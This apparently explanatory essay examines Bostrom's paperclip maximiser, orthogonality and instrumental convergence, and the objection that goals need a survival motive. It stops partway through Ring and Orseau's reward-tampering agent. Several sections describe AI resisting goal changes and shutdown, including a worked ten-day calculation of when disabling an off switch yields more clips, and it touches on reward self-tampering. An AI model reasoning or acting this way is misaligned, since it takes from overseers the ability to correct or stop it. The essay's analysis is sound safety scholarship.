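# The paperclip maximiser: goals without a survival motive, and the objection that its utility function is mis-specified

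## Bostrom's scenario of 2003 and the terms needed to read it

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a machine far more intelligent than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and later parts of space, into places for making them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, published it in 2003, and it has since become the standard illustration of how a very capable artificial intelligence could destroy humanity without malice. Some readers think it shows how strange a machine's goals could be, while others think it shows the danger of giving a powerful machine the wrong instructions. The original text gives some support to both readings.

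*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) is a six-page conference paper that mentions paperclips in two sentences, several pages apart. Bostrom describes the paper as "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". A journal version appeared in the *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* (Bostrom, 2006). The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, from scientific invention to good judgement and dealing with people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is not integrated enough to count as a single intellect.

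The definition concerns performance and leaves open what a superintelligence would want. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, at least so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, but that its original motivations would be up to its designers. So the machine in the example may understand ethics better than any philosopher and still make paperclips.

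### The two passages

The first passage comes from a list of eight ways in which superintelligence would differ from ordinary technology. Bostrom opens the list with a warning against anthropomorphism, or picturing the machine as a person, and the seventh item is that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. For example, a superintelligence might have the highest goal of serving humanity, or some particular human, and feel no desire to revolt or to "liberate" itself. He also thinks it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and to resist with all its might any attempt to alter that goal.

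The passage describes no programming error, no deaths and no change to the Earth. Bostrom presents the willing servant and the paperclip maker together to illustrate a claim about which minds are possible, namely that a mind can be intelligent without having human motives such as resentment of servitude. One possible case would be enough to establish this claim, whether the case is silly or sinister. He doesn't argue here that such minds are possible, and says only that they seem to be. He later gave a general form of the claim the name "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

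Bostrom returns to the paperclip example near the end of the paper, where he asks whether people should delay or hasten the arrival of superintelligence. One risk he lists is failing to give the machine "the supergoal of philanthropy". Its builders might make it serve only a select group, or a well-meaning team might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". Such a mistake could produce a superintelligence with paperclips as its top goal, which "starts transforming first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. A subtler failure would be a false utopia that people might now judge desirable but that lacks things essential to human flourishing. Bostrom warns that "we need to be careful about what we wish for", but he concludes that building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible seems to minimise the overall risk, since it could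 protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnology in war.

This second claim is about causes, and it requires more than the first. Somebody has to make the mistake, the machine has to become too powerful for anyone to stop, and its goal has to stay the same once it is in place. The claim about possible minds requires none of this, so either claim could fail without the other. If someone showed that engineers will always catch a mistake of this size before they switch the machine on, the warning about programmers would no longer apply, but a mind that wants only paperclips would still be possible. The first passage would be false if no intelligent being could have paperclips as its sole goal. The second would then lose its example but keep most of its point, because a mistake could still produce some other bad goal, and the false utopia does not depend on an arbitrary goal.

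Bostrom does not say what the programmers' mistake was. A well-meaning team seems unlikely to have simply typed in "make paperclips". They might have written some other objective that had the same effect in practice, or built a system that ended up with a goal nobody had written down. The remark about wishes suggests that the objective was badly worded, but "designing its goal system" is broad enough to cover either possibility. Earlier in the paper, Bostrom suggests that the designers could partly remedy bad wording by asking the superintelligence to work out what they meant. This could help only if the machine were already disposed to serve them, which may be why he says next that the choice of its top-level goal is of the utmost importance.

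### Goals, utility and maximisers

In 2003, Bostrom used "top goal" and "supergoal" for what is now usually called a *final goal*, which is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent is anything that chooses its actions in view of their outcomes. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. Almost everyone who buys paperclips has getting them as an instrumental goal, because they want them for holding sheets of paper together.

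An early exchange shows how easily a final goal can be mistaken for a means to something else. In February 2004 Keith Henson, a contributor to the mailing list SL4, suggested that a paperclip-making machine might start to think about what paperclips are for, switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, which do a better job, and then reconsider how papers should be held together at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the safety of advanced AI, replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004): "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was imagining a machine that made clips for some purpose and so would have reason to drop them if it found a better way to serve that purpose, whereas a machine whose final goal is paperclips has no such reason.

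Yudkowsky later applied the case to humans in a conversation with the writer Sam Harris. His own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He imagines that a being from another dimension offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would work out how to make a great many paperclips. They would still harvest food, since starving people make no clips, and they would research better methods. Making clips would be an instrumental goal for these people, whereas it is a final goal for the maximiser, but their planning would look much the same.

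A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference entry on the example, gives the machine an exact one. Its utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If clip number *i* exists for *t*ᵢ seconds, then

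U = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + …

with one term for every paperclip there will ever be. Twice as many clips of the same durability are exactly twice as good, however many there are already.

An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it needs a way to compare gambles. The *expected utility* of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Take a machine that has to choose between two actions, and for simplicity let every clip last equally long, so that only the number counts. It can keep its old factory running and be sure of 1 million clips. Or it can pull the factory down and try an unproven design, with a 10% chance of 20 million clips and a 90% chance of none:

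- keep the old factory: 1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000
- try the new design: 0.1 × 20,000,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 2,000,000

The machine tries the new design, although it will most probably end up with nothing. An agent that wanted a million clips and had no use for more would keep the old factory, which is certain to produce them, while the new design has only one chance in ten. Both agents calculate equally well, but they value clips differently. The literature calls the first a *maximiser*, meaning an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility and treats no level as enough.

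If the new design also requires the machine to flatten a village, the sum does not change, because the utility function contains no term for villages. Nothing in the calculation represents hostility either, which is the point of Yudkowsky's slogan for the example, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". People are simply made of atoms that have other uses. A maximiser also has reason to stay in operation and to gather matter and energy, since each of these raises the expected number of clips. The claim that agents with very different final goals would share such instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence.

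In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maximiser in terms of two factual questions: how many paperclips result from a given policy, and which policy leads to a very large number of them. A system that keeps working out which policy leads to the most paperclips, and then carries out that policy, is a paperclip maximiser. It doesn't have to enjoy paperclips, believe they are good, or calculate perfectly. The reference entry allows for a machine of limited powers, as long as it always prefers, of any two actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

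In the 2003 paper, Bostrom writes only of goals, not utility functions. The phrase "as many paperclips as possible" describes a maximiser, so it is fair to restate the goal as a utility function, but doing so adds precision that the original lacks. It also makes it easy to object that the function is the problem.

### Why the machine keeps its goal

In the first passage, the machine resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom gives the argument for this two sections later, where he presents it as good news because it explains why a superintelligence that starts out friendly to humans would remain so. A "friend" who seeks to turn himself into somebody who wants to hurt you, he writes, is not your friend. The steps of the argument are as follows.

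1. At each moment an agent judges its options by their consequences for the goals that it holds at that moment.
2. One of its options is to change its top goal from X to Y.
3. The agent believes that if it came to want Y, it would make X less likely.
4. So, by the standard of X, changing the goal is worse than keeping it.
5. So an agent that chooses rationally will not change its goal.

Let X be paperclips and Y staples. If the machine keeps its goal, it expects a million clips. If it rewrites its goal, all its wire will go into staples and it expects no clips. The rewritten machine would be perfectly satisfied with its staples, but that satisfaction doesn't count in the decision, because the machine compares the two options before the change and counts only clips. The argument depends on its first step, that the machine judges its options by the goal it has when it chooses.

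Bostrom says only that it will "generally" be irrational for an agent to change its top goal, and the third step shows where the exceptions lie. If someone credibly promised to run ten paperclip factories for ever on condition that the machine adopted staples as its goal, the change would bring more clips and the machine should accept. The argument also covers only deliberate change, so it does not rule out change through a programming error or damaged memory. The machine has the same reason to prevent others from changing its goal, since a programmer's rewrite would mean just as many lost clips. Whether it could prevent this depends on its power, which Bostrom discusses separately when he supposes that the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled and able to thwart any interference.

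More important, Bostrom limits the whole argument to a machine that has "a definite, declarative goal-structure" in which one goal clearly stands above the rest. Declarative means, roughly, that the goal is stated explicitly in the system, so that one could point to it as the machine's purpose. Bostrom doubts that human beings are like this. They have a "complicated evolved mental ecology" of drives, desires, plans and ideals that compete with one another and shift with the person's state. It is often not obvious which goal is on top, and there may be no top goal at all. He concludes that the reasoning need not apply to people.

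He then concludes that this is a good reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure. The condition is therefore something he recommends to designers, and his argument does not show that a machine built differently would keep its goals. He does not mention the drawback that a structure that would keep a friendly machine friendly would also keep a paperclip machine making paperclips, so designers who chose the wrong goal would make that goal permanent too.

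Later retellings tend to leave out Bostrom's condition. LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, has an encyclopedia entry on the example titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. In it, the machine will not revise its goals, because doing so would result in fewer paperclips. The entry can state this without the condition because it describes any such machine as "a goal-seeker, a utility-function-maximizer", which makes the condition true by definition. That is legitimate in a thought experiment, but it leaves open whether any machine people actually build will fit the definition.

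In the exchange with Henson, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine can learn everything it needs to turn the world into paperclips, and yet "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". He guessed that Henson was thinking of something else, such as reinforcement on neural networks, where the machine's picture of the world and its computation of utility are not cleanly separate. When they are separate, learning changes the machine's beliefs about steel and factories but not its goal. The five steps give no assurance that the goal stays fixed without that separation. Developers in the 2020s build their most capable systems from neural networks and train them partly by reinforcement, so the difficult case from 2004 is now the usual one.

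### Who wrote of paperclips first, and why paperclips

Bostrom's paper is the usual reference for the example, but it is probably not where paperclips first appeared. He and Yudkowsky had for years been writing to Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. In March 1999 another member, Billy Brown, wrote that he could not see a superintelligence worrying about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom (1999) answered "Why not?" in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. The idea that a superintelligence might worry about its supply of atoms, which is part of the scenario, was therefore under discussion four years before the paper, though without the paperclips.

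The paperclips appear on the same list on 11 March 2003, in a thread titled "who cares if humanity is doomed". Yudkowsky wrote that he would be less disturbed if the hostile AIs he had in mind were going to have any of the qualities under discussion, apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom's paper became public more than four months later, when he presented it at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August. It was on his website by 5 August. The order of these dates does not prove that Bostrom took the example from Yudkowsky's message, since authors have to submit conference papers well in advance and he may have been writing that same spring. The paper cites two works by Yudkowsky on other points and credits nobody for the paperclips.

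Neither Bostrom's nor Yudkowsky's memory settles who came up with the thought experiment. When Harris asked whether it came from Bostrom, Yudkowsky said "As far as I know, it's me", then added that "it could still be Bostrom". In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message that he remembered writing. The revision history of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* entry shows that it first credited Bostrom's paper, then conversations between the two men in about 2003, and finally Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. The earliest text with a known date is Yudkowsky's, but an unrecorded conversation would explain the evidence about as well as either man borrowing from the other.

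The two texts describe different scenarios. Yudkowsky's sentence mentions a mind with nothing in it but intelligence and paperclips, which is close to Bostrom's first passage. Only Bostrom describes the well-meaning programmers, their mistake and the conversion of the Earth. Yudkowsky later said he had been thinking of a goal that nobody gave the machine.

Bostrom never explains why he chose paperclips, except by calling the goal arbitrary. According to a later explanation on LessWrong, paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little apparent danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A machine built to abolish cancer could do so by killing everyone who might get it, which would make the same point, but readers would start to argue about whether the goal was noble and how its designers should have worded it.

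In the conversation with Harris, Yudkowsky explains the choice of paperclips by recalling an argument he was having at the time. Somebody had said that humans have no right to constrain the path of things smarter than themselves, since whatever such beings create will be very worthwhile, even if we cannot say what it will be. He had some sympathy with this, so he wanted an outcome that would be worthless even to a person with the most generous view of what might have value. Paperclips met that requirement, whereas a strange alien art might deserve the benefit of the doubt. The title of the 2003 thread fits this recollection. However, because paperclips are ordinary factory products, readers may imagine a manager who ordered them, though no such person appears in either of Bostrom's passages.

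### Two objections

Some critics object that the paperclip goal looks arbitrary only because the example removes the survival motive, a drive to go on existing that they say living things hold as a final goal. They argue that without it any goal is as good as any other, so the arbitrariness comes from how the example is set up, and we can't use it to draw conclusions about intelligent beings that have something to lose.

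Others object that the disaster comes from a mis-specified utility function, one that ranks outcomes differently from how its designers wanted them ranked. They argue that when a machine faithfully pursues such a function, the result is evidence of an error in writing the objective and shows nothing about intelligence.

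## The older argument that only what can perish has goals, 1943 to 1980

The idea that only things that can perish have goals was decades old when Bostrom wrote about paperclips. It grew out of a dispute over whether machines could have purposes, which began when engineers learned to build weapons that followed their targets.

### A torpedo with a purpose

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. That essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), sets aside what an object is made of and considers only how it acts on its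 surroundings and responds to them. It calls behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and relied on examples to make the distinction. Designers build a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A target-seeking torpedo's movement is, and they called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

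Unlike the clock, the torpedo has negative feedback, which means that its distance from the goal controls its behaviour. Suppose the ship lies ten degrees to the left of the torpedo's course. The sensor registers the error, the rudder turns the torpedo left, and the turn eases off as the error shrinks. If the ship moves, the torpedo corrects its course again. A torpedo that corrects too strongly overshoots first one way and then the other, swinging more widely each time until it misses. Rosenblueth and his colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback, and proposed reserving the old word "teleology" for behaviour that negative feedback controls, in both animals and machines.

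On this account, a machine can have a goal without being alive, and its goal need not include its own survival. For example, a torpedo blows itself up when it reaches its goal.

The account fits a paperclip maximiser less well. The torpedo's error falls to zero when it hits the ship, but a maximiser never reaches a final condition, because more clips are always better. It would still have to reach many definite conditions along the way, such as a finished furnace or a full store of ore, and feedback could guide it to each of them.

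### Jonas on need

The philosopher Hans Jonas replied in a critique of cybernetics reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He argued that the feedback account confuses carrying out a purpose with having one. The torpedo carries out the navy's purpose. Feedback explains how it finds the ship, but hitting or missing makes no difference to the torpedo.

Jonas thought that the torpedo lacks need. An animal hunts because it is hungry, and it is hungry because its body constantly uses up material that it has to replace. A machine such as a torpedo still exists when it isn't running, but an organism dies if its metabolism stops. For Jonas, this is why an organism is concerned about its own existence, and why food or danger can matter to it.

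The contrast between storage and death is not quite as sharp as this suggests, since some seeds and bacterial spores can lie almost inactive for years and then revive. A bigger difficulty is that needing something doesn't imply being concerned about it. A candle flame goes out unless it keeps drawing in wax and oxygen, but hardly anyone thinks a flame is concerned about anything. Having to keep going may be necessary for having a stake in what happens, but it can't be sufficient. Jonas also did not dispute the engineering, and he could accept that the torpedo will find the ship while denying that it wants to.

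### Rand's indestructible robot

In a lecture of February 1961, later printed in *The Objectivist Ethics* (Rand, 1964), the novelist Ayn Rand illustrated the argument that only what can perish has goals. She asked her audience to imagine "an immortal, indestructible robot" that moves and acts but that nothing can affect, change or damage. She said it would have nothing to gain or lose and could not regard anything as for or against it, so it could have no values and no goals.

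1. A value is something that an agent acts to gain or keep.
2. An agent can act for a goal only where it faces an alternative.
3. The one fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living organisms face it.
4. The robot does not face it.
5. So the robot has no goals and no values.

Suppose the robot makes paperclips. Nothing can hurt the robot, but a flood can still carry off its wire, and it may end the year with a million clips or none, depending on what it does. That looks like an alternative in the sense of step 2. To reach her conclusion, Rand also needs the premise that an outcome can be a real alternative for an agent only if it affects whether the agent goes on existing. In step 3 she uses the word "fundamental" instead of arguing for this premise. The philosopher Michael Huemer, who rejects Rand's ethics, grants in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*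 that she is right in one sense, because an agent that does not exist has no choices, and so every other alternative depends on whether it exists. But it doesn't follow that the choice to exist settles how to make all the other choices, just as having to be alive to play chess doesn't make chess a way of staying alive.

Step 3 also has problems. Huemer points out that fire destroys houses. The matter of a house survives the fire, but so does the matter of a dead animal. If the point is that living things must act to continue existing, the same is true of a storm cloud, which must absorb water vapour. Rand also holds that all the automatic functions of an organism are directed to the single goal of keeping it alive, though she explains in a note that she means only that they have this result. Huemer replies that they have other results too, such as body heat and offspring, and that if natural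 selection favours any one of them, it is the copying of genes. Pacific salmon, which die after they spawn, fit his description better than hers. This is a problem for the objection that survival is the final goal of living things and that the paperclip example leaves it out.

It is unclear what Rand's robot is like, so Huemer considers the possibilities. If it isn't conscious, he agrees that it has no values, but then the example suggests that values depend on consciousness. If it is conscious but has no feelings, desires or moral beliefs, he agrees again, but then the example suggests that values depend on those. If it does have them, he sees no reason to deny that it has values. Rand also stipulates that nothing can affect the robot, which means it could not perceive anything, and that it cannot change in any respect, which means it could not move. A test of whether mortality matters should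 remove only mortality, so Huemer imagines an immortal robot that loves several people, is passionate about classical music and seeks philosophical knowledge. It seems to have a great deal to lose, since the people it loves can die.

The same reasoning applies to humans who stopped ageing. Some of Rand's followers have used her robot to argue against extending life indefinitely. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies answers that even an indestructible being with human ways of thinking could enjoy music, games and invention. Having something to lose, then, appears to require only that the world can go better or worse by some standard the agent holds, not that the agent can die. Whether a machine can hold such a standard is a separate question, since Huemer stipulated that his robot has feelings.

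The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a different objection in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ayn Rand* (2010), he held that the example assumes what Rand needs to prove, that nothing can harm a non-living thing. Real robots break, sometimes because they did their job badly, so by Rand's own test they could have values. The same applies to Bostrom's machine, since he never says it is indestructible. The entry credits another objection to the philosopher Eric Mack, who argued in 1984 that even if values presuppose life, a person might consistently treat survival as a means to something else, such as the glory of God.

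Rand's defenders answer that consistently pursuing any other ultimate end would lead to death. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations that mostly sides with Rand, includes an email by Elliot Temple that unintentionally gives a reason to doubt this. Temple observes that anyone who wanted to maximise death throughout the universe would need space travel, and so would have to stay alive and cooperate with others for about the next million years. Temple takes this to favour Rand's ethics, but the agent in the example looks after itself even though its final goal is the opposite of life.

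### The robot that piles up stones

The best defence of Rand is a letter to Nozick from Harry Binswanger (1977), a philosopher and associate of hers. In an example very close to the paperclip maximiser, Binswanger imagines that the indestructible robot gathers stones into piles. Setting aside what its designers wanted, he asks why we should call the piles its goal when it also leaves footprints, which nobody thinks are its goal. He answers that only a benefit to the agent's life could pick out one effect as the goal. Similarly, he says, the heart both pumps blood and makes sounds, and we call pumping its function partly because pumping benefits the organism and the sounds do not.

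The 1943 essay had already supplied another way to tell a goal from a side effect. Suppose someone scatters the robot's stones. The robot gathers them again, goes round a wall put in its way, and looks further afield when stones run short, but does nothing when rain washes out its footprints. The pile is then its goal, and the footprints are a side effect. This test makes no reference to the robot's survival. It also correctly treats pumping blood as the heart's goal and the heart's sounds as a side effect, because the body makes the heart beat faster when blood pressure falls but has no comparable mechanism for keeping up the sounds. A robot that dropped stones without correcting for anything would fail the test, and Binswanger would be right to say that it had no goal.

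Binswanger has a second reply, to which the test doesn't apply. Nozick had asked why the robot could not read *Atlas Shrugged*, Rand's 1957 novel, be convinced by its arguments and act on them. Binswanger answers that nothing the robot then did would be for the sake of anything, because in the example the outcome "makes no difference to it". But a robot that rebuilds its pile whenever someone knocks it down does respond to the outcome, so Binswanger must mean that the outcome is neither good nor bad for the robot. Jonas said something close to this about the torpedo.

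### Autopoiesis

If having goals depends on being alive, it helps to know what living things do that flames and storm clouds don't. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana came to this problem when his medical students asked him what had begun when life began and had stayed the same since. He recalls in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) that he could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but could not tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. He and his colleague Francisco Varela developed an answer, autopoiesis, or self-production, in a book first published in Chile in 1972.

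Their definition, which *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) quotes in full, describes a network of processes that produces components. The components must continuously regenerate that network through their interactions, and they must also make the system a distinct unit in space.

Enzymes inside a cell turn nutrients into new enzymes and into the fatty molecules of the cell's membrane. The membrane holds the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react. If the membrane tears and the cell can't mend it, the contents leak out, the reactions slow, and the cell stops making new membrane and falls apart. Nutrients constantly come in and waste goes out, so the matter in the cell changes while the way its parts produce one another stays the same.

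A flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it is not autopoietic because it builds no boundary. According to *Autopoiesis outline*, a summary of the book, Maturana and Varela exclude for similar reasons autocatalytic reactions, whose products speed up the reaction that made them. An ordinary paperclip factory does not qualify either, because it makes clips, while people and other factories make its walls and machines. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis necessarily involves instability as well as self-production. If so, the definition makes what Jonas called need more exact, and it separates a cell from a storm cloud, which Rand's criterion could not do.

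Maturana did not think autopoiesis gave cells goals. He writes that purpose, goal, use and function "had to be rejected", because they describe a system by its relation to something else and he wanted to describe living things as autonomous. The 1972 book has a chapter on the dispensability of teleonomy, the apparent purposefulness of organisms. Weber and Varela's *Life after Kant* (2002) combined autopoiesis with Jonas's philosophy and argued that together they give a new understanding of natural purposes. Critics who use autopoiesis against Bostrom need this later view, because on the original one living things such as bacteria don't have goals any more than machines such as torpedoes do.

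### Behaving towards an end and caring about it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a system behaves as if it had a goal, which observers can test by moving the target, blocking the path and watching for corrections. The second is whether anything matters to the system, so that events can be good or bad for it. Rosenblueth and his colleagues were answering the first question and Jonas the second, so both could be right about the torpedo. Rand moves between the two, starting from what an agent acts to gain and ending with what can be for or against it.

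Goal-directed behaviour and caring about an outcome can each occur without the other. A torpedo steers towards a ship, but there is little reason to think it cares about reaching it. A patient who wakes during surgery while still paralysed can do nothing, yet the pain matters very much to them.

Bostrom's warning about the Earth depends on the first question, because a machine that reliably steers the world towards more paperclips is just as dangerous if nothing matters to it. For the survival objection to count against the warning, its defenders would have to show that a system with nothing at stake could not keep steering towards a goal for long, or could not do so in situations its designers never foresaw. Neither Jonas nor Rand tried to show this about a machine's behaviour. Their arguments bear more directly on Bostrom's claim about possible minds, because someone who thinks a real goal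 has to matter to whoever holds it can deny that the paperclip machine has any goal.

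## Survival as a means to any goal, 2008 to 2025

In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any machine with a goal will have a reason to keep itself in existence. This is nearly the reverse of the view of Jonas and Rand, who held that only something that has to keep itself in existence can have goals. On Omohundro's view, the paperclip machine needs no survival motive, because it would defend itself in order to keep making paperclips.

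### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves and act increasingly like the rational agents of economic theory. They would also tend to protect themselves from harm and their utility functions from modification, and to acquire resources and try to use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He also discussed exceptional systems that would want to modify their own utility functions.

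Omohundro's usual example was a chess robot. At the conference where he presented the paper, the roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. According to *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), Omohundro answered that even a chess robot could do harm, because without very careful design it would resist being turned off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives a shorter version of the argument. The robot's goal is to play good chess, it can't play when it is off, and so it should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, but that at some of his lectures people stood up, red in the face, to object.

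The same reasoning gives the robot other instrumental goals, such as getting computing power to run its algorithms and money for chess books and tutors. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system might copy itself and scatter the copies, so that losing one would matter less. The system would still usually protect the original, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of anyone else's.

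*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that optimisation algorithms have no use or meaning outside the search space that people defined for them. A chess program considers sequences of legal moves, none of which includes someone pulling the plug, so more computing power would make it better at chess without leading it to guard the plug. This seems right about ordinary chess programs, and it shows that Omohundro's argument assumes an agent that represents itself, the off switch, and what the switch would do to its plans. A machine that could turn the Earth into factories would have to represent much more than that, so the objection doesn't help much against Bostrom's case.

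### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012) set out the theory behind the example as two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. Bostrom qualifies this in two ways. He applies it to "more or less" every pairing of an intelligence level with a goal, and he says only that such pairings are possible "in principle".

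"More or less" allows for exceptions that Bostrom accepts. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means that the combinations are logically possible. Bostrom says that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might not be easy in practice, though he thinks simple goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making paperclips, would be easier to build in than humanlike values.

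Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is narrower than what some philosophers mean by rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Someone could likewise call the paperclip machine deeply irrational without denying that it is intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

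Critics may reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that its factories do terrible harm, and that this would move it to stop. Bostrom answers with a theory of motivation that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine that wants only clips could learn that its factories cause suffering, and this knowledge would give it no motive to stop.

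The thesis doesn't depend on Hume, though. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire for paperclips might outweigh them. A machine might also plan very well without having those beliefs. Bostrom adds that a machine might be so alien in construction that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires, and its builders could still give it any goal. Refuting the thesis would therefore require showing that no powerful planner could lack moral knowledge or act against it, not just that such knowledge motivates human beings.

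Bostrom argues that we can predict some of what a machine is likely to do, even if its final goal could be almost anything. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology, and more resources.

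All five have exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and digests part of its brain, which it now has little need for. More intelligence would be wasted on an agent in that position. An agent with good advisers may likewise have little use for more knowledge of its own.

Humans often seem to value their survival for its own sake, but Bostrom agrees with the critics that designers could build a machine that does not. If the machine's goal lies partly in the future, though, it can usually do more for that goal by continuing to exist. Under a fairly wide range of conditions, it would therefore care "to some degree" about its survival as a means.

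Bostrom thinks preserving the goal is more basic than preserving the machine. Software can move to another computer or copy itself exactly, so it may have little reason to preserve any particular body as long as something continues to pursue the same goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Their objection mostly doesn't affect the argument for survival, since a machine that will still have the goal of making paperclips tomorrow has a reason to be running then.

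Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He notes that nobody would normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though many people with very different aims do so. The paperclip machine's interest in its survival similarly follows from a calculation and disappears if that calculation gives a different result.

### Ten days of paperclips

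Suppose a machine makes 100 clips a day and has ten days to work. Each morning there is a 10% chance that somebody switches it off for good. The chance that it is still running is 0.9 on day one, 0.9² on day two, and so on. If it simply works every day, it expects

100 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 586 clips.

Or it can spend day one making itself safe from later shutdown. It still runs the risk on the first morning, and it makes nothing that day, but afterwards it has nine days of undisturbed work:

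0.9 × 9 × 100 = 810 clips.

So it protects itself, and it would do so even though its utility function contains no term for its own existence. Now let the task last a single day. Working gives an expected 90 clips and self-protection gives none, so the machine works and leaves the switch alone. The answer depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the goal reaches:

| Length of the task | Clips expected if it works every day | Clips expected if it spends day one on self-protection |
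|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90 | 0 |
| 5 days | 369 | 360 |
| 6 days | 422 | 450 |
| 10 days | 586 | 810 |

With these numbers, self-protection yields more clips if the task lasts six days or longer. However long the task runs, the unprotected machine's expected total never exceeds 900 clips, while the protected machine's rises by 90 with every extra day. A paperclip maximiser of the kind Yudkowsky defined counts clips over the lifetime of the universe, so its horizon is about as long as a machine's could be.

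Besides the horizon, the choice depends on the risk of shutdown and on what happens afterwards. If the chance of shutdown is 1% each morning instead of 10%, then over ten days working gives about 947 clips and self-protection gives 891, so the machine keeps working. If an identical machine takes over at once whenever the original is switched off, working gives the full 1,000 clips, while spending a day on self-protection reduces the total to 900. The machine then has no reason to save itself, as Bostrom's remark about copies suggests.

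These cases also show the difference between survival as a means and a survival motive. An agent that held its own survival as a final goal might disable the switch even if its task lasted only a day and a perfect replacement was available. When a machine resists shutdown, observers therefore have to ask what shutdown would have prevented it from achieving. Researchers have since run shutdown tests on language models, whose goals and time horizons can't simply be read off a formula.

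### When staying in operation becomes the whole goal

In 2011 the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an agent that, unlike the machine in the ten-day example, never goes back to its task after protecting itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers idealised agents with unlimited computing power and adds two features missing from earlier models of this kind. The agent can alter its own inputs, using what they call a delusion box, and the environment can alter the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die.

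Consider an agent that seeks reward, where the reward reaches it as one of its inputs.

1. The agent chooses whatever brings it the most reward over time.
2. With the delusion box, it can set its reward to the maximum at every moment.
3. Once it has done so, nothing it achieves in the outside world can raise its reward further.
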